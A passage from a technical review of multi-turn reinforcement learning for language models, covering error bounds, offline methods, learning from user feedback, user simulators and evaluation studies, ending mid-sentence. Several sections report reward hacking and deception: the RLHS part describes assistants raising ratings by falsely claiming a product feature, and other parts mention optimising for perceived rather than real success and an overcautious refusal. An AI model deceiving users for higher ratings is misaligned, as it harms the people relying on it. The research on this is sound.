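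The prediction assumes that the model will continue to behave as it does now. Suppose the current model writes the same letter whatever the tenant answers. Asking is then worth only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so Q^π is higher for writing the letter at once. Asking becomes worth 0.8 only after the model has learned to use the answer, and the developer has to estimate Q^π again to detect this. The developer can estimate Q^π from logs of whole conversations or with a simulator. Gao and colleagues use a simulator to continue the conversation from each of two replies and compare the final rewards. On average, the difference between these rewards equals the difference in Q^π.

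### How errors can build up over a conversation

Even with an accurate reward, static-context training has another weakness. The model learns from conversation histories produced partly by another policy, but in use it responds to histories produced partly by itself. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on how much this distribution shift can change the total reward.

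Let π′ be the policy that generated the stored replies and π the trained policy. At turn t, ε_t measures how differently the two respond to the same history. It sums the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each reply, then averages that sum over the histories that π′ produces. It ranges from 0, if the policies respond identically, to 2, if they never give the same reply. A value of 0.05 means that 2.5% of the probability has moved from some replies to others. Δ_t measures the difference between the two policies' histories at turn t in the same way. Each turn's reward lies between −R_max and R_max.

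1. Users begin their conversations in the same way under both policies, so Δ₁ = 0.
2. Now take each history together with the reply to it. These pairs can differ because the histories already differed, or because the policies respond differently to the same history. The total difference is at most Δ_t + ε_t.
3. The user then answers. Users follow the same rule U in both cases, so their answers cannot increase the difference. This gives Δ_{t+1} ≤ Δ_t + ε_t, and therefore Δ_t ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_{t−1}.
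4. The expected reward at turn t differs by at most R_max · (Δ_t + ε_t), which is at most R_max · (ε₁ + … + ε_t).

In the sum over all H turns, the first turn's deviation counts H times, the second turn's H − 1 times, and the last turn's once:

|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R_max · [ Hε₁ + (H − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_H ]

If the deviation is ε at every turn, the expression in brackets equals ε · H(H + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, H. With a deviation of 0.05, the limit is 0.75 R_max for 5 turns and 2.75 R_max for 10 turns.

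Interactive training avoids this mismatch because the model learns from its own conversations, but a simulated user introduces a different one. For the second bound, Wang and colleagues hold the policy fixed and compare a real user with a simulator. Let δ_t be the difference between their probabilities for the next message, averaged over real conversations, and let Δ_t now be the difference between real and simulated histories. The histories at the next turn can differ because they differed already, or because the simulator reacts differently to the same conversation. Again Δ_{t+1} ≤ Δ_t + δ_t. If the reward for a turn can depend on the user's reaction to it, the same addition gives

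|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max · [ Hδ₁ + (H − 1)δ₂ + … + δ_H ]

A simulator that deviates by 0.05 at every turn therefore has the same limits, 0.75 R_max and 2.75 R_max. This is a version of the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh (2002). According to the survey, some researchers keep runs in a learned simulator short, for example under ten steps, because errors compound in this way.

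### What the bounds do not prove

Wang and colleagues' first bound gives the largest possible difference in reward between π and π′. The actual difference may be far smaller or zero, and it can also be an improvement, since training is meant to make π achieve a higher reward than π′. The bound therefore does not show that static-context training fails, although Wang and colleagues present it as evidence that such training is fundamentally limited. It also applies equally to a policy trained interactively, because the derivation does not depend on how the developer trained π.

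The quadratic growth is also less of a concern because longer conversations have more reward to lose. The limits of 0.75 R_max for 5 turns and 2.75 R_max for 10 are 15% and 27.5% of the largest possible totals, 5 R_max and 10 R_max. As a share of the total, the limit grows only about in proportion to the number of turns. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, only the final turn earns a reward, so Step 4 applies just once and the limit is R_max · (ε₁ + … + ε_H), or 0.25 R_max for 5 turns and 0.5 R_max for 10.

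The bounds become too pessimistic for long conversations. The difference between two sets of histories can never exceed 2, but the sum of the deviations can grow indefinitely. If each turn adds 0.05, the sum passes 2 after 40 turns. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the usual bounds on simulator error are quite loose because they overestimate how such errors compound, and derives a tighter one.

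Quadratic growth can nevertheless occur. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies imitation learning, in which a model copies an expert's recorded actions without seeing any reward. It cites a three-state environment, constructed by Ross and Bagnell in 2010, in which the classic quadratic bound is exact. But it also proves that quadratic growth can often be avoided without interaction. This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the model uses the same parameters at every step and is trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual one in supervised fine-tuning. Under these conditions, the model's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with length, and it need not grow at all if the total reward has a fixed maximum.

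These results do not carry over directly to static-context training, which learns from rewards. Language models also choose their replies partly at random, and for random experts Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when every step earns a reward. It is avoidable under a condition close to recoverability, which means that a single bad action does little harm if good actions follow. Conversations vary greatly in how recoverable they are. If a tenant reads an unsuitable letter and explains the problem, they have lost one turn, and the model can still write the right letter. If the tenant has already sent the letter to the landlord, a better reply at the next turn may come too late.

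## Can stored conversations teach a model to plan several turns ahead?

Offline training can use logs of complete conversations, including how each one ended, as well as single replies. The model does not converse with anyone during training.

### Satisfying preferences and pursuing goals

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Levine, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for such training in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*. Levine observed that ChatGPT gave compelling answers but almost never asked clarifying questions. RLHF had trained it to produce text that people prefer, not to choose each message as a step towards a goal. A tutor's goal, for example, might be the student's score on an exam after the lesson. Neither the student nor an annotator can easily tell which of two explanations will raise that score, but a log of lessons and exam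 results contains evidence about it.

Learning to plan several turns ahead by trial and error would take an impractical number of conversations for every new application. Levine therefore proposed using logs of people talking to people, such as teachers with students, salespeople with buyers, or support staff with customers. A model that imitates these logs also copies the mistakes in them. Offline reinforcement learning instead estimates which actions lead to good results and favours those. But the logs must record the right result. Levine notes that a support system might learn to maximise customers' belief that their problem is solved, because that is easier to record than whether the problem is actually solved.

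### Combining parts of different conversations

Levine imagines a technical-support log in which one expert is friendly but weak on hard problems, and another solves hard problems but does not calm angry customers. A model could learn to do both, even though no expert in the log does, because it could learn from some conversations what improves a customer's mood and from others that customers in a good mood have the patience for a long repair.

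Suppose immediate technical instructions solve the problem for 50% of angry customers, and a friendly opening always calms them. In the stored conversations, half of the calmed customers then get good instructions, which work 80% of the time, and half get poor ones, which work 10% of the time. The friendly opening therefore has an average success rate of 45%, which looks slightly worse than giving instructions immediately. But a model can learn to always follow the friendly opening with good instructions, which raises its success rate to 80%.

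Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, turned this idea into a training method, ILQL. Levine was a co-author. ILQL estimates the value of each possible next token:

Q(h, a) = R(h, a) + γ · max Q(h′, a′), taken over tokens a′ that the log contains after h′

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the next token, and R is any reward received at that step. h′ is the conversation after a is added, including the other speaker's answer if a ended the model's turn. γ, set to 0.99 in the experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. Q^π is based on the model's current behaviour, but this Q is based on the best continuation found in the log, which raises the value of the friendly opening from 45% to 80%.

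The restriction to logged tokens is necessary because a neural network gives a value to every token, including those that never followed h′ in the data. If no expert ever offered a refund, the log has no evidence of how customers would respond, but the network might still predict a 95% success rate. Taking the maximum over all tokens would select this overestimate and pass it back to every earlier step. In interactive training, the model would try offering refunds and correct the value from the results, which it can't do offline.

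ILQL approximates the restricted maximum with a second estimate, V(h), which it fits only to the values of logged tokens. Errors count with weight τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when Q is below it. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average, or 45% for the calm customers. At τ = 0.9 it is 73%, and it approaches 80% as τ approaches 1. To write a reply, ILQL adjusts the probabilities of π₀, here a model trained to imitate the log:

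π(a | h) ∝ π₀(a | h) · exp( λ[Q(h, a) − V(h)] )

The number λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The formula resembles the exact solution to the RLHF objective, but it uses a forecast of the rest of the conversation instead of a score for the finished reply.

Two real conversations almost never contain the same text, so combining them depends on the network recognising that two customers are in a similar state. Levine expected pretraining to provide much of this ability, but considered it an open question how well this works in practice, since much of what matters in a conversation is in the speakers' minds.

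### What ILQL achieved

Snell and colleagues first tested ILQL on Wordle, a game in which a player guesses a hidden word from clues about its letters. They built a log in which good opening guesses usually led to failure, because a deliberately bad player had copied a strong player's first two guesses and then kept repeating them. ILQL still tended to rate the strong player's moves higher, while the same method with τ = 0.5 rated the other moves higher. The advantage was smaller on games reconstructed from people's Twitter posts, where ILQL scored −2.13 on average and the τ = 0.5 version scored −2.23, with one point lost for each wrong guess.

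They then trained GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, to ask questions about a hidden picture. The model lost a point for every turn until the answers made the picture easy enough to identify. In one harder version, it also lost two points whenever the other speaker answered "yes" or "no". In another, the same penalty applied to a wider range of uninformative answers. To avoid these penalties, the model had to predict how the other speaker would respond to its questions.

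| Training method | Identify the picture | Penalty for "yes" or "no" answers | Penalty for uninformative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Same method, τ = 0.5 | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Imitating the best conversations | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Imitating all conversations | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

ILQL did not help in the basic task, where, according to Snell and colleagues, the people in the log already asked nearly optimal questions. It helped greatly when the goal differed from theirs. The version with τ = 0.5, which learns how logged conversations tended to turn out instead of assuming the best continuation, achieved 94% of the full improvement over plain imitation in the second task and 88% in the third. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on assuming the best continuation. Another model answered the questions in the test, so the scores do not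 measure how well ILQL would do with people.

### Weighting whole conversations by their results

ILQL needs three networks during training. A simpler approach gives each stored conversation a single reward and imitates conversations in proportion to it. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, derive this from the objective for whole conversations. (The work later appeared as *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*.)

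Let u be the probability of a conversation under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the model that produced the log. The policy's expected reward equals the average of r · u over the log, where r is the conversation's reward. In a long conversation, u can become enormous because it multiplies the ratios for every reply. Mukherjee and colleagues replace it with 1 + log u, which is never larger than u, so with non-negative rewards the result is a lower bound on the true objective. Apart from constants, it is

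J(π) = E[ r · (log π(y₁ | s₁) + … + log π(y_H | s_H)) ], averaged over stored conversations

The user's messages drop out because their probabilities, given the conversation so far, are the same under both policies, so the developer doesn't need a model of the user. But the bound is accurate only near the logged behaviour. It replaces a ratio of 2 with 1.69, and a ratio of 10 with 3.30.

Every reply in a conversation also gets the same weight. In the support example, the friendly opening would get the same low weight as the poor instructions that often followed it, which is the mistake ILQL is designed to avoid.

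In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked on questions from six datasets, including science exams, database queries and mathematics tutoring. In each three-step conversation, the user asked for a solution, encouraged the model to think harder, and requested a final answer. GPT-4o's score for the conversation served as the reward. The better version of the method, SWiFt, compares each reward with those of other attempts at the same task, so training discourages replies from worse-than-average conversations. It had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments. On one set of science questions it reached 79.9%, compared with 69.9% for imitating only the highest-scoring conversations and 64.0% for a form of DPO applied at each step.

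Despite the title, these experiments did not test whether a model learns to ask useful questions, because the user followed a script and never clarified anything. Some of the gains may not reflect better conversations. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, SWiFt raised accuracy from 28% to 70% when the model wrote out its reasoning, but GPT-4o's overall score for the conversations, the reward that training was meant to maximise, fell from 5.87 to 5.59. The model may partly have learned to state its answer in the form the checker expected. Mukherjee and colleagues also did not compare their method with online training.

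In *DRIFT*, Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a related method to compare training on stored conversations with online training. They sampled conversations once, weighted each by the exponential of its reward, and trained the model only on the last reply. The model had up to five attempts at each problem and received the same message, "Incorrect. Please think again.", after every failure. Across six mathematics and general reasoning tests, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 60.5% with stored conversations and 60.2% with online training over several turns. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.6% with stored conversations and 56.1% with online training. Online training took much more computing time as the number of turns grew.

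*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for programming. The researchers cut stored attempts into partial conversations and trained the model to write the next program for each one (static-context training). This method matched two online methods that trained on whole conversations. They based it on the observation that a model can recover from a bad program in one step.

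These results show that some tasks with several turns do not require live interaction, but the tasks tested are unusually well suited to stored data. The feedback in *DRIFT* is always the same, so a new reply cannot get a response that is missing from the log, whereas a new question to the tenant could. Mu and colleagues leave open-ended dialogue to future work and acknowledge that their method can only strengthen useful behaviour already in the stored conversations. Reweighting those conversations would therefore not teach a model to ask clarifying questions if none of them contained one.

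### Learning from what real users wrote next

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, worked with messages from real users. The team, based mainly at Meta, calls its approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). It used WildChat, a public log of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o sort the users' messages:

| Type of message | Share of all user messages |
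|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Renewed attempt with feedback | 26.51% |
| Renewed attempt without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, 83.15% of messages are renewed attempts with feedback. Conversations average 2.54 turns, so few last that long, and those that do may be the ones in which users were still trying to get what they wanted.

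How much feedback researchers find depends on how they define it. Excluding first requests, about 36% of the messages Jin and colleagues counted are renewed attempts with feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, also used WildChat but found that only 17% of follow-ups expressed a negative judgment and 1% a positive one, while 82% were neutral. Jin and colleagues' count includes messages such as a request for 20 more ideas, this time creative ones, which need not mean that the first 20 were bad. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of later user messages. GPT-4o-mini agreed with their labels on whether a message contained feedback only 42% of the time. GPT-4o may do better, but the exact percentages from automatic sorting still call for some caution.

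RLHI uses these messages in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites an unsatisfactory response using the user's follow-up. DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original when it has only the conversation up to the original request and a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from past conversations. If users often have to ask for statistics, the model can learn to include them from the start. The second method also covers requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 responses to a request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and online DPO trains on the best and worst.

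Both methods learn from whole conversations but improve one reply at a time. Suppose the model drafts a first notice for the tenant, who then explains that the landlord has ignored three complaints. The rewritten letter would be a final warning, and training would favour it as the answer to the original request, even though other tenants want a first notice. A follow-up is most useful for this kind of training when it expresses a lasting or widely shared preference. When it supplies a new fact, training on the rewritten letter does not teach the model to ask for that fact.

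Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had OpenAI's o3 compare its responses with ChatGPT's original ones, judging as the user would. Before this training, the model won 32.5% of comparisons. Training on rewrites raised this to 52.0%, or 54.9% when the model also received the persona at test time. Training with the persona-based reward model raised it to 51.3% without the persona and 52.5% with it. The latter method reached 77.9% on AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions.

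Much of this improvement did not depend on the users' reactions. Training on rewrites that the model produced without seeing the follow-ups still achieved 46.3%, so the follow-ups account for less than a third of the gain from 32.5% to 52.0%. A reward model that did not use personas achieved 47.9%, and 77.0% on AlpacaEval. Personas helped more with personalisation, adding 8.3 points.

In a separate human study, ten people judged 50 turns each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, and preferred the model trained with persona-based rewards to the untrained one 74.0% of the time. The preferences were clear, but participants were judging responses to other people's requests, much as annotators do. The study also did not compare RLHI with the versions that ignored users' reactions.

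Without a reward model to remove poor training pairs, the gain from rewrites in the o3 evaluation fell from more than 20 points to 2.5. Other studies show why unfiltered reactions are risky to learn from. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for complying with harmful requests, and Peng and colleagues found users complaining about correct refusals. Correcting 572 such complaints among the 186,000 reactions used to train Peng and colleagues' reward model raised its accuracy at recognising appropriate refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%.

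Liu and colleagues also found less benefit from rewriting. They had a stronger model answer requests that had drawn complaints, either from the request alone or from the request, the earlier response and the complaint. On one of their two logs, a reward model scored the answers written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time when it was not given the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. An answer that satisfies one user's complaint may thus be a worse answer to the original request. Training on answers written with the complaint helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

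In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model without rewrites or reward models. They calculate how likely the model finds each token of a stored response, first without the user's next message and then with it. Training lowers the probability of tokens that become less likely with the message and raises the probability of those that become more likely. An unrelated follow-up barely changes these likelihoods, so it has almost no effect on training. After training on 14,000 conversations selected for useful feedback, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval. With randomly selected conversations it reached 50.7%, but its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly. The stored responses came from older OpenAI models, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the training.

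RLHI has a similar mismatch. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama. Some follow-ups may therefore complain about faults that the new responses do not have. The persona-based method generates new responses during training but never shows them to a user. Jin and colleagues expect "major gains" from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, though they did not test one. Such a model would at least learn from each reaction together with the response that caused it.

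## What can each kind of training record about the user's experience?

A user's reaction to a reply is only part of their experience. They came with a need that the assistant may or may not have met, they spent time and effort, and they may have become confused or annoyed. Afterwards they lived with the result, and over weeks of use they may have learned something or come to rely on the assistant. The table shows what a developer can normally learn about each part.

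| Part of the experience | Annotators' preferences | Stored logs | User simulator | Live users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of one reply | Yes, as an outsider sees it | Only if the user comments on it | A model's estimate | Yes, if asked |
| Whether the real need was met | A guess about someone else's need | Sometimes, if the user or a later record confirms it | Yes, for the need written into the simulator's instructions | Yes, if asked or tested, though users can be wrong |
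| Effort and time | Little, from a single reply | Number and length of messages, and times if saved | Number and length of messages, but no human effort | Yes, including edits and pauses |
| Confusion or frustration | A guess | Only if expressed | Acted out, not felt | Only if expressed or asked about |
| Later consequences | A forecast | Only if linked to a later result | Simulated | Yes, with follow-up |
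| Change over weeks | No | Only if one person's conversations are linked | Only what the designer assumed | Yes, with long follow-up |

Logs are records of live conversations, so both kinds of training can capture some of the same information about a user's experience. But a developer with live users can also ask them a question, try a different reply or check back a month later, while a developer working from logs has only what someone saved.

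Interaction alone does not show whether a user is satisfied. Suppose a simulated tenant writes "Perfect, thank you" because its instructions are to finish once the letter mentions the ignored complaints. The developer learns that the model obtained this fact and used it, but nobody was satisfied, so the thanks are no evidence that a real tenant would be. A real tenant does have an experience, but the developer has to infer what it was. A tenant who stops replying may have sent the letter, given up or been interrupted. An emoji or a return visit also needs interpreting.

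A simulator may still predict how people would rate an assistant, but only people's own ratings can confirm this. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine models. In each conversation, a person worked with one model on a mathematics problem or a document, then rated the model. Simulated users also talked with the models, and a language model rated those conversations. When the simulators had detailed profiles of the real users, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures compare 27 groups of conversations, so they do not show that a simulator can predict one person's satisfaction. The profiles also came from the real users' conversations, which a developer would not have for a new user. Simulators can also make an assistant look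 more successful than it is with real users. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users and over 82% when leading models played the user.

### Why an annotator's verdict differs from an end user's

An annotator guesses what the writer of a request wanted and follows the company's instructions about which qualities to value. They don't use the answer, so they never find out if, for example, a recipe fails or a landlord ignores a letter.

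End users also differ from one another, so a single annotator's verdict can't represent all of their experiences. Dou and colleagues found 186 pairs of people who had written about the same topic with the same model. The two people rated the interaction differently in 78.5% of pairs, and by more than one point on a ten-point scale in 41.9%. Some of this may reflect different habits in using the scale. But in 12 of the 34 pairs who had worked on the same mathematics problem with the same model, one person reached the right answer and the other did not.

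*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes a related problem called objective mismatch. Developers judge the reward model, the policy and the finished assistant by different measures, and success by one measure does not guarantee success by the next. Reward models typically agree with only 60% to 75% of the human choices held back for testing, and those choices come from a fixed dataset that doesn't match the end users. The policy can therefore learn habits that score well but do not help anyone. The paper's example is a Llama 2 model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

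DPO closes the gap between reward model and policy, but the policy still learns from the annotators' choices. Lambert and Calandra support their argument with examples but do not measure how much of users' dissatisfaction comes from the mismatch.

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) directly compared the user's view with an outsider's in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, using four models from before ChatGPT. They also distinguished judging the final output from judging the process, and quality from personal preference. These three distinctions give eight combinations, and standard tests cover only one, an outsider's judgment of the final output's quality.

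In one task, people corrected model-written summaries of news articles. They changed about 12 words per summary from TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and about 16 from the much smaller TextBabbage. They also rated TextDavinci as more helpful, 4.2 to 3.4 out of 5, although only the difference in editing was statistically significant. But outside evaluators found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article and only 65% of TextDavinci's.

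TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles, which keeps a summary accurate but may not make it a good draft. Labellers in OpenAI's 2019 experiment also favoured copied sentences, possibly because these were easy to check. The users rated helpfulness and the outsiders rated consistency, so comparing their ratings does not isolate the effect of who is judging.

Users, too, can misjudge whether a model helped them. Lee and colleagues had 350 people attempt crosswords with a model's help. People found TextDavinci more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but those using it got significantly more letters right on only one puzzle and did significantly worse on another. Lee and colleagues suggest that fluent, confident misinformation may have seemed helpful. To find out whether an assistant met a user's need, a developer should therefore check the result as well as ask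 the user.

### Whether the need is met over a whole conversation

A reply can look good by itself and still lead the conversation to a wrong answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers over later messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing at most one piece to reveal in each message and rephrasing it.

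The instructions covered Python programming, database queries, calls to software tools, elementary mathematics, table captions and document summaries. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times with each of 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction one piece at a time than when they received it whole. When they received the same pieces together as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss.

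Much of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues measured a model's aptitude by its 90th-percentile score across ten attempts, and its unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points. The models often guessed missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept relying on that answer after the user had supplied contrary information. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with whole instructions and 59.1 with split ones. Adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said raised the score to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss.

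The test was strict in that a model that sensibly asked for three missing facts would still receive only one at a time. But the simulated user always supplied everything in the end, and never changed their mind or gave up as real users might. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction into only two pieces made both models much less reliable.

Newer models lose less accuracy when a request is given gradually, but the loss is still large. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same method and measured the loss in points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.6 Luna lost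 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok scored highest on whole instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so scores on complete requests do not reliably predict which model will lose the least on gradual ones.

How well models handle requests spread over several messages also depends on the task. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), eight models lost 36.3 points on average when a task was spread over several messages, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on programming in every version of the test. *ToolTurns* (2026) found a smaller decline on tasks that require software tools. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. But the follow-ups were different requests, and the judge could not see the tool results from earlier requests, so some of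 that decline may come from the scoring.

Li and colleagues also tested how the models' earlier replies affected their scores, by replaying the users' messages with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but the effect varied greatly by task. Scores for calling software tools rose by 22.3 points, while scores for programming fell by 13.3, perhaps because a later program often builds on an earlier one. A model's earlier replies can therefore help or harm its later ones, and judging each reply in isolation would not capture this effect.

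These studies do not show that static-context training caused the losses, because they did not compare models trained in different ways. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to misunderstood intent rather than lack of ability. A second component that rewrote the user's vague messages as explicit instructions substantially reduced the loss. This is consistent with models scoring well when they receive all the pieces together, but it does not show which kind of training would best teach a model to work out the intent by itself.

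Even a test of whole conversations may record little besides whether the model answered correctly. In the test by Laban and colleagues, a correct answer after eight messages scores the same as one after two, although a real user would have spent more time and perhaps lost patience.

### What users think but do not write

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to note what they were thinking during their conversations with a language model. Each person used one of 20 models, without being told which, for two everyday tasks of their own choice, spending up to ten minutes on each. They recorded why they had sent a message or how they felt about a reply, producing 10,174 notes that the models never saw.

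One participant, an inexperienced traveller, asked for help preparing for a trip and received a standard checklist. In a private note, they called it generic and complained that it ignored the conference they were travelling to. In their next message, they asked only for a more structured breakdown. Someone reading the log would probably conclude that the user disliked the format.

Users' messages often left out what they had written in their private notes. A language model rated how well the messages covered the notes, from 1 for no overlap to 5 for full coverage, and the average was 3.22 for reasons and 2.00 for reactions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer the notes from the conversation. Their guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions on a similar scale, even though the models could see the user's next message when there was one. A reward model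 that has to judge satisfaction from a transcript lacks the same evidence.

*ThoughtTrace* found that 72.2% of the recorded reactions were clearly positive, while about 24% expressed dissatisfaction with a reply's relevance, presentation or scope. Yet users retried or revised an earlier request in only 2.9% of their messages, and they usually extended the task whatever they thought of the reply. Continuing a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the user is happy with it. In the same conversations, there were 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes but only 450 in the messages.

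The team then trained Qwen3.5-4B on rewritten replies, much as in RLHI, using either the user's messages or their private notes to guide the rewrites. On Arena-Hard, a test of following instructions, the model's style-adjusted win rate rose from 22.5% before training to 43.6% with messages and 48.1% with notes. Some of the extra gain from notes may come from having more than twice as many complaints to learn from. The test also did not measure whether the participants themselves would have preferred the new model.

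Asking people for their thoughts may make them more critical or more definite than they would otherwise be, as the team acknowledges, and people can report only thoughts they are aware of. But the notes show that a developer can store much more of a user's experience than a normal log contains, and can use it in training without live interaction.

### Judging after the consequences

Even a user's honest opinion at the end of a conversation depends on a prediction of how useful the model's replies will turn out to be. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a model can therefore raise its ratings by influencing that prediction, without being more useful. For example, if a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has a certain feature, the customer may be pleased until the television arrives without it.

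In simplified form, let s be the true state of the world, U the value of the outcome to the user, and z the user's state of mind after the conversation. The value behind an immediate rating is

V_foresight = E[ U(s) ], where s comes from the user's beliefs b(· | z)

The assistant's reply changes z, and so it changes the beliefs used in the average. Liang and colleagues instead obtain the outcome from a separate model, P_W, that does not see the conversation:

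V_hindsight = E[ U(s) ], where s comes from P_W

A customer needs an 8K television, but the shop has only 4K ones. Buying an unsuitable set is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying the cheapest suitable set would be worth 1. If the assistant falsely claims that a set is 8K and the customer is 95% sure of it, the purchase seems worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0, so the lie looks better at that moment. Once the customer learns that the set is 4K, the lie is worth −1.

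In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the judge sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, using a larger Llama model as both customer and judge. Satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and delayed ratings, but the real value of the customers' choices fell with immediate ratings and rose when the judge saw the outcome first.

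Two hundred people each used one of two assistants in a simulated shop. Both assistants were trained with DPO, one on immediate judgments and the other on judgments made after the outcome.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
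| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have found the assistants about equally good. As with Zhang, Knox and Choi's labels for clarifying questions, the improvement came from better-informed judgments and did not require conversations during training.

The experiment was much simpler than real life. Participants had assigned requirements, read prewritten replies, and learned only whether the product met the requirement. The judgments used in training came from a language model, so the study does not show how badly human annotators would have misled the first assistant.

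Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcomes do little harm, because the assistant's replies cannot influence them. This removes the incentive to deceive the judge about the outcome, but a consistent error could still distort training. For example, if the simulator overrated one brand's reliability, the assistant could raise its score by steering customers towards that brand, and only records of real purchases would reveal the mistake.

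### How the user changes

People adapt to a model even within a single session. In the crossword study by Lee and colleagues, players gradually asked fewer full questions and typed more short keywords. As people worked through ten summaries, they needed fewer edits with TextDavinci but more with TextBabbage. The system showed each model the user's earlier corrections, so TextDavinci may have been better at learning what the user wanted. Judgments of individual replies would not have recorded either trend.

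Changes over weeks are harder to measure, and none of these studies followed people for that long. A developer would have to link each person's conversations, with their consent, and find out what they can now do without the assistant. The developer would also need a comparison group, since people learn, change jobs and lose interest for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A simulated student can appear to improve over a simulated term, but its rate of learning comes from its designer's assumptions or from the model simulating it.

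## How is a model trained against a simulated user, and how lifelike are the simulators?

Interactive training takes so many conversations that developers mostly use simulated users. Phan and colleagues, who built the MIMESIS simulator at Meta, trained an agent in 100 rounds, with eight conversations on each of 64 tasks per round, for a total of 51,200 conversations. Dou and colleagues paid between $5 and $7 for each conversation with a person. At that rate, the same training run with people would cost about $300,000.

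### One round of training

Each task gives the simulator a goal that is hidden from the model. Suppose the simulator plays the tenant with the broken heater, who now needs to send a final warning. The simulator opens by asking only for a letter about the heater. The model and the simulator then take turns until the simulator writes a stop signal or the conversation reaches a limit, which Phan and colleagues set at 16 turns. A program or a judge model that is given the goal then scores the whole conversation.

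Many recent projects turn these scores into an update with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If R is a conversation's score, its advantage is

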